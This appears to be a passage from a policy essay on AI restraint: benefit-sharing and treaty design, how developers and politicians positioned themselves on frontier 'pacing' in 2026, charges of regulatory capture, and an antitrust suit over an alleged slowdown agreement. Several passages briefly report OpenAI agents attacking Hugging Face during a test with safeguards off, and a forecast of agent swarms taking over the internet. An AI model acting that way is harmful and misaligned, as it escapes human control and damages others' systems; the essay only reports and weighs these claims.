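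Shares are more secure compensation than promises about future profits. Dennis and colleagues describe a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. The fund would own the shares from the beginning, and their value would rise as the companies grew more powerful, so compensation would grow with the imbalance. A government could still seize or freeze the shares, as Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's foreign reserves in 2022. A fund that held shares in companies from several countries would be less exposed to any one government.

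Money also carries little risk of spreading dangerous capability, unless the recipient spends it on chips. The main weakness of the Windfall Clause as compensation is that it would help humanity in general, whereas a state that closed its laboratories would want to be paid for doing so. An American company's promise to donate to the poor, for example, would give China no particular reason to sign a treaty.

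### Tighter limits on those ahead

A treaty could instead place stricter limits on the leaders, as the Montreal Protocol did with rich countries. A cap at the leader's present level has this effect in practice, because only the followers can still advance. Exemptions for small companies apply the same principle within a country.

The follower doesn't have to wait for payment, because it catches up a little every month that the leader pauses training. If the leader resumes, the follower can too, and it keeps whatever progress it has made. Fearon notes that a rising state may have good reason to limit the sources of its own strength, since doing so can prevent an attack. Great powers once followed a practice called "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals make gains too.

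But now the follower is the one gaining strength, and the leader has to trust it to stop at the ceiling. In the invented example, suppose the treaty lets the follower draw level. If the follower could then break the agreement and secure 60 for itself, the leader could count on only 35 of the 95, less than the 48 it expects from racing. The leader would refuse for the same reason the follower did when it had to close its laboratories.

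Good verification makes this less likely, since the leader can resume as soon as it sees the follower pass the ceiling. Letting the follower catch up gradually also helps. If it may close a quarter of the gap each year, the leader can check its behaviour three times before the two are level.

The ceiling also has to be well below the level at which models become dangerous. Otherwise the treaty would help several developers reach that level when only one might have. In the racing model by Armstrong and his co-authors, teams were less careful when the race was close, so helping the followers catch up and then letting the limits lapse would be a mistake.

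### Limits that expire unless renewed

A disadvantaged country may accept a bad deal for three years that it would reject for thirty. Fearon argued in 1998 that states have more reason to hold out for good terms when a deal will last longer. If one version of an agreement is worth one unit more per year to a country than another, the better version adds a present value of (1 − e^(−rT))/r, where T is the agreement's length in years and r is the country's annual discount rate.

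| Length of agreement | Discount rate 10% | Discount rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 years | 6.3 | 9.1 |
| Permanent | 10 | 50 |

A patient country has 25 times as much to gain from holding out for better terms in a permanent agreement as in a two-year one, so it should be much quicker to sign the short one. The short agreement's advantage shrinks if everyone expects the first terms to become the starting point for every renewal.

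Expiry also gives followers a remedy for broken promises, since a follower that is unhappy with its treatment can regain its freedom by declining to renew. The NPT began with a similar provision, which required its members to decide after 25 years how long to extend it. The non-nuclear states could have offered a shorter extension until they saw more disarmament. In 1995 the members instead extended the treaty indefinitely in return for further promises, and the non-nuclear states lost that leverage.

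However, the freedom to leave gives the follower little bargaining power if it has closed its laboratories and lost its researchers to other jobs, because it could not return to the race as soon as the treaty expired. To keep that power, it would have to keep a team together and its chips in working order, which the leader would probably see as preparation for cheating.

An expiry date gives the same freedom to a party that has grown stronger. The naval treaty let any member leave at the end of 1936 with two years' notice, and Japan did so to escape its low rank. For AI, expiry could also cause a sudden jump in capabilities, as the end of a pause could. Governments could lessen this risk by letting only the disputed terms expire. If they failed to agree on new shares, the rules that favoured one side would lapse, but the ban on the most dangerous training runs would remain.

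### A say in setting the rules

Many countries have had almost no part in writing the rules so far. A United Nations report found that the G7 countries took part in all seven of the major international AI agreements and initiatives it counted outside the UN, while 118 countries took part in none. Dennis and colleagues suggest "sharing governance" as a form of benefit sharing. O'Keefe wants the likely recipients to be "in the driver's seat" when governments decide what to share, partly because some poorer countries feel that the nuclear programmes fell short of their promises.

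Giving the losing countries a vote costs the leading countries no money, spreads no dangerous technology, and takes effect from the first day. Its value depends on the voting rules. The Montreal Protocol requires two-thirds of voting members to approve tighter limits on a chemical, including majorities of both the developing countries and the rest. Developing countries can therefore block a change that hurts them, but cannot impose one on the others. The MIRI draft gives vetoes only to the United States and China, so other members would depend on one of those two to veto a measure they oppose.

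Votes matter only while the leader respects the result. A leader that no longer needed the other members could ignore their votes, just as it could stop paying them.

Joint projects try to prevent this by giving members a part in building the technology. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes an international body that would develop advanced AI and have a mechanism for dividing the benefits fairly among members. States that would otherwise be left out of the race could influence the project's direction. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho and colleagues, 2023) describes a looser version, which would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to people the market serves badly.

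How well a joint project solves the problem depends on where its computers are. If they are all in Nevada, the American government could take them over and dismiss the foreign staff. If members in several countries each held chips or parts of the model that the project could not run without, a takeover by any one member would be harder. But more locations and more people with access also mean more opportunities for theft. The MAGIC proposal calls for broad international representation among its researchers, but acknowledges that security checks may narrow the selection.

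A few countries already have more leverage than a vote would give them, because they control parts of the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips, and Japan and South Korea supply other essential parts. If the United States promised these countries a share of the benefits and then broke its word, they could stop supplying it. This would hurt the American leader for as long as it needed new chips, so a promise to the Netherlands is more believable than the same promise to Kenya.

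## Whether positions on restraint follow self-interest

Compensation can win over a company or country that opposes a measure because it expects to lose from it, but does little to persuade someone who thinks takeover is a fantasy or who expects rivals to cheat. How much compensation could achieve therefore depends on why people hold their positions.

If parties base their positions on the share they expect to get, their rank in AI development should predict those positions. Leaders should favour a freeze, which keeps everyone else behind them, and oppose limits that apply only to leaders. Latecomers should oppose a freeze and support limits on the leaders. The table compares these predictions with the positions people took between July and December 2026.

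| Who | Place in the race | Position | Prediction from rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Leader | Slow the best models, no freeze | Freeze |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Leader | Pacing, with shared limits | Freeze |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Close behind, or level | Supports a slowdown | Limits on leaders only |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Behind | "Dario is right" | Limits on leaders only |
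| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Behind | Did not join the others | Limits on leaders only |
| Smaller developers | Months behind | Against a freeze, wary of rules | Against a freeze, for limits on leaders |
| Employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" | Work for several frontier companies | Slow down together | Same as their employers |
| Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | Not in the race | Pause, then a permanent ban on superintelligence | None |

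### Where rank explains positions and where it fails

Self-interest best explains the position of the smaller developers, who object that a freeze would lock in the leaders' advantage. But self-interest should also make them want limits on the leaders, and none of the smaller developers NPR quoted asked for any.

Start-ups and their investors behaved similarly in 2023, when President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Few start-ups would have had anything to report at first, because probably no one had yet used that much computation. Press Herald's *Big Tech wants AI regulation. The rest of Silicon Valley is skeptical* (2023) describes a protest letter from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which the heads of Mistral and other start-ups also signed. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, said that reporting to the government would probably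 make new technology harder and more expensive to develop.

They may have expected the rules to apply to them later. Start-ups also dispute that revenue exemptions spare them the burden of compliance, according to Lawfare. Or they may dislike regulation regardless of their rank.

Amodei's position is the hardest to explain by self-interest. In August he wrote on X that Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would slow the very best models without constraining companies that are catching up, and that this "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs". If positions followed self-interest, a leading lab such as Anthropic would oppose a rule that favors companies behind it. Amodei risked little by supporting the rule while no such law exists, and his support for chip controls on China does fit a leader's interest. Still, a leader that mainly wanted to keep other American companies behind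 it would more likely have proposed a freeze.

It is harder to tell whether Musk and Hassabis are following their self-interest. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier and that the others will struggle to catch up. Yet both men backed Amodei within hours. Their support fits the interests of latecomers if pacing slows only the best models, but not if it slows everyone. Musk's three words don't show which he meant, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that he outlined no specific policy.

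Musk has also changed sides. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* recounts that in 2025 he replied "Indeed" when David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, mocked a defender of Anthropic. Between that reply and his support for Amodei, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which may have changed his mind. Another possible explanation is self-interest, since SpaceXAI was losing money and a slowdown would let it spend less. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause, the same month he set up xAI.

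A critic can find an interest behind almost any position in this way. If Musk had opposed pacing, people would have said that he wanted to catch up. The idea that positions follow self-interest is testable only if it specifies the relevant interest in advance, and a company's rank alone predicts positions poorly. Microsoft's Satya Nadella appears on NPR's list of executives who supported a slowdown, but Zuckerberg does not. Meta and SpaceXAI are both behind the leaders, so rank cannot explain why Musk joined the supporters and Zuckerberg did not.

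The employees' July statement acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*. Many employees of AI companies own shares in them, and slowing down together protects those shares better than slowing down alone. But someone who cared only about safety would also prefer a joint slowdown, because a company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. The statement is therefore weak evidence about motive. A resignation is stronger evidence because the person gives something up. Jacob Coxon publicly warned about the danger when he left Anthropic shortly before Amodei's essay, and it is difficult to see how he gained financially by leaving a company that was about to go public.

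Sanders and Casar have no AI company to protect, and they ask for the strictest measure. They resemble the outsider in the invented example, who expects no share of the benefits. Their position could win them votes, because AI is unpopular in the United States. But their pause would at first preserve the lead of big technology companies, and neither man is an ally of those companies. They seem to have accepted that side effect for the sake of the ban.

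### Three reasons to object

People who oppose a slowdown may think the danger is small, expect to lose their share, or doubt that anyone can check compliance, and each objection calls for a different response.

| Reason for objecting | Who raises it | What might change their minds |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is small | Trump, some academics | Evidence of danger |
| The measure would cost them their share | Smaller developers, Chinese state media | Exemptions, compensation or a different design |
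| Nobody can check compliance | Critics of speed limits on research | Better verification |

Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Some academics also doubt the danger. Scientific American reported that the computer scientist Mark Riedl wrote of a "hype train" about AI systems that improve themselves. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects to Amodei's forecast that a swarm of agents might take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. The July attack did happen, but OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the test, and Amodei does not explain how he got from that incident to his forecast. This is a fair criticism of the forecast, but it does not show that the danger is small.

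A low estimate of the risk also makes people care more about their share. By the acceptance condition, a party that thinks a measure would cut the risk only from 1 to 0.5 percent must keep at least 99.5 percent of its share to accept it. Trump has two reasons to refuse such measures: he thinks the risk is low, and he does not want to give up any of America's lead. His refusal doesn't show which reason matters more. To find out, one would have to offer him a measure that left the lead intact.

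Chinese state media object mainly to who would benefit from the proposed agreement. China Daily compared it to a club whose founders write the membership rules before announcing the guest list. The newspaper correctly understood that Amodei wants to widen America's lead over China.

Doubts about verification need not follow self-interest, since people who accept the danger and would give up some of their share can also have them. The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 test ban treaty covered nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not detect them from a distance. Amodei's model for a speed limit on self-improvement is SALT, the Soviet-American talks that limited missiles, which satellites can count. However, no instrument can measure how fast a company's AI is improving itself.

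Domestic rules have a similar problem. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz writes that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that companies promised, because companies have intellectual property to hide. He supports compulsory risk reports but worries that a company could write one that satisfied the law but revealed little.

Some opponents of Amodei's plan want more restraint, unlike Trump, who opposes regulation. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators cannot approve models case by case, because nobody knows how to reliably predict what a model might do. They fear that companies would continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval" (quoted in Common Dreams).

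### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture since at least 2025. He argues that it uses fear to obtain rules that only it can easily follow. Semafor's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship repair tour in DC* quotes him describing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He repeated the charge in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker claimed to have heard that Amodei expected Anthropic to become perhaps the only private company in the world. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense".

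The charge is stronger if it rests on financial incentives rather than on Amodei's sincerity. Suppose a leading company has $50 billion in annual revenue and spends $20 billion of it on training new models. If all the leading companies slow down together and halve their training budgets, this company saves $10 billion a year. It comes out ahead unless it loses more than $10 billion in revenue, a fifth of its total, to companies behind the leaders. If it slowed down alone, it would also lose customers to the other leaders. A company that cared only about profit might therefore want what Amodei proposes, a slowdown that every leading company joins.

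Maya Mikhailov, who runs the software company Savvi AI, says in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that most business customers don't use the newest models, so selling existing ones brings in more money ahead of a stock market listing. But these customers can also switch to cheaper models, so the leading AI companies would need protection from cheaper rivals to benefit from a slowdown. Mikhailov expects a slowdown to invite regulation of open-weight and Chinese models. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) compares this to letting the makers of brand-name medicines design the approval process for generic ones.

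Il Foglio applies the same suspicion to embedded evaluators. Anthropic accepts them voluntarily and asks governments to impose them on its competitors, which economists call raising rivals' costs. Bruce Yandle calls alliances between moral and self-interested supporters of a regulation "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans closed the legal shops. Il Foglio thinks Anthropic is both the Baptist and the bootlegger.

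The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* compares putting evaluators inside every AI company to publishing railway rates in the nineteenth century. Railway companies that had agreed to keep prices high lobbied for published rates so that no member of the cartel could secretly offer a discount. Evaluators would likewise reveal which AI companies were breaking an agreement to slow down. A safety agreement and a cartel both depend on catching cheats, so Amodei's support for verification cannot show which of the two he has in mind.

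The magazine also questions the evaluators' independence. It says that METR receives some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. It also says Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. A rival company that had to let such evaluators in would have reason to ask for different ones, even though these connections do not prove that an evaluation is wrong.

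### Amodei's reply

In the August post, archived from his own account and quoted in Kahn's report of the exchange, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He gave several examples, starting with the revenue threshold in SB 53. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, had a lower threshold, and Anthropic objected to it. The federal tests that Anthropic supports are more rigorous for the best models than for weaker ones.

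Anthropic's published framework supports him, because its revenue and spending thresholds exempt small developers. Covered companies would have to issue a risk report at least every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A ten-person start-up would have to do none of this, which answers the Washington Examiner's complaint that such a firm could not afford to comply.

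The reply is weaker for companies just above the thresholds, which pay proportionally more than Anthropic, and for developers of powerful open-weight models, who cannot add safeguards after release. It also does not cover Chinese companies, which Anthropic openly wants to hold back.

In August, Amodei said that pacing hurts the leaders and helps their challengers, but his September essay promised that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". These claims can both be true if he meant advantage over challengers in August and over other leaders in September. But companies that hear only the September claim will expect to keep their lead over everyone, and if the August claim is right, their lead over challengers would shrink.

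Sacks fears rules so heavy that they crush Anthropic's rivals. Charlie Bullock of LawAI makes nearly the opposite charge, because he fears rules too light to restrain Anthropic itself. He agrees with much of Amodei's November essay but says the only federal bill Anthropic has supported was the leaked draft, and he thinks its lobbying is consistent with a company that wants as little oversight as possible. The draft is better evidence for Bullock's view, since it exempted small companies and required little of large ones.

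Earlier research also points to weak rules as the more common worry. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy. They mainly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. These opinions come from a small group and predate the 2026 proposals, but they suggest that a company can capture policy by keeping the rules weak as well as by burdening its rivals.

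### First in the market, first in politics

In *Regulating AI*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Callander (2025) explains why early companies have an advantage in shaping the rules. An industry gains political power as it grows, while policymakers learn what harm the technology does mostly by watching people use it. By the time policymakers know which rules they need, the industry may be strong enough to block those rules. Callander describes this as a race between policymakers and a new interest group.

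The first companies to enter a market are also the first to enter politics. If a newcomer with a different technology threatens to overtake them, they can lobby for standards that suit their own approach. Newcomers who expect this will copy the established approach and may leave better methods unexplored. In AI, a standard that required developers to monitor every user would suit companies that run models on their own servers, but developers that publish their models' weights would find it almost impossible to meet.

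Callander's chapter is theoretical and doesn't measure AI companies' influence. He says that an interest group's power depends on how many votes it can deliver, how sympathetic the public finds it, how much money it has and where its voters live. Frontier developers have a lot of money but few employees, and Kahn describes the public's view of AI as overwhelmingly negative, so the developers may have less influence than their wealth suggests. But money alone can achieve a lot. The cryptocurrency industry, for example, became the largest political donor in the 2024 American elections.

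Callander's remedies include a new agency devoted to AI, created before the industry becomes too powerful. He accepts that companies might capture this agency too, but thinks a dedicated one is more likely to resist them. His argument makes fear of capture a reason to regulate early, whereas Sacks treats it as a reason not to create a regulator. Callander also hopes the industry will be politically divided, because companies that lobby against each other reveal what they know. One such division is the dispute in Massachusetts between Anthropic and its two largest rivals over outside evaluators.

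### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the companies agreed, largely on 12 September, to progress more slowly than they would have under competition (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They also cite the employees' July statement as a sign that the coordination began earlier. They allege that slower progress harms subscribers by giving them less for their money.

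The plaintiffs do not dispute the danger. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. They object to companies deciding together to slow down while customers bear part of the cost. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). This is another dispute over distribution among people who fear the same thing, this time between companies and their customers.

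Amodei had foreseen this problem in his September essay, where he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI could start building confidence in its safety without waiting for an exemption or legislation. He was right about admitting evaluators, which a company can do without consulting its rivals. Agreeing with rivals on a common speed is legally much riskier.

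The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, says that a court could treat a pacing agreement as competitors restricting output or slowing innovation, and that existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. A good motive may not help much. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding and claimed that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Winning plaintiffs can also collect three times their losses, so companies have a strong reason not to discuss a common pace without an antitrust waiver.

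However, the plaintiffs must first prove that an agreement existed. Altman and Musk publicly agreed with an essay, but neither named a speed, and rivals may lawfully reach the same opinion. Google also released a series of new frontier models in October and November, which will make it harder to show that subscribers lost anything.

The rulings so far do not settle any of this. The court had not approved Buist v. Anthropic as a class action by 3 October, according to Levine (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*. SpaceXAI then tried to split off the claims against it and take them to arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026). In November the judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026) in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. SpaceXAI at least had a clear interest in getting out of the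 lawsuit, which concerned an agreement its owner had praised.

### What motive can and cannot show

Anthropic's gains from pacing are not evidence of whether its models could escape human control. Similarly, a company that sells smoke alarms profits from a law that requires them, but to find out whether the law is necessary, one would compare deaths in houses with and without alarms, not look at the company's profits.

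Kahn makes a similar argument about restaurants. Large chains can probably comply with food safety rules more easily than small restaurants, and they have more political influence. Yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules. Restaurants are much cheaper to start than AI laboratories, so the comparison is weak evidence of how many AI companies would survive regulation. But it shows that a rule can favour big companies and still be worth having.

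Good intentions do not change a measure's side effects. A fixed compliance cost burdens small companies more than large ones, even when the regulator imposing it has no financial interest. Sanders and Casar gain nothing from Anthropic's success, but a freeze they wrote would protect Anthropic's lead as much as one Anthropic wrote.

A company's motives matter more when outsiders have to take its word. For example, only Anthropic knows whether the evidence it removed from METR's report was really a roadmap for rivals. Motives also affect which of several equally safe measures a company will support, and whether it will keep its promises once they become expensive.

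In his November essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic can move other companies towards safer practices more effectively if it is in the lead, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Someone who sincerely believes this will defend Anthropic's lead for the sake of safety, but will behave much like someone who wants the lead for its own sake, so sincerity is not always reassuring. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic could set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees that this works to some extent, but less effectively.

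To test how far Anthropic's commitment goes, Bullock proposes that someone write the strong federal bill Amodei's essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the bill. He predicts that it will not, but says he would love to be wrong.
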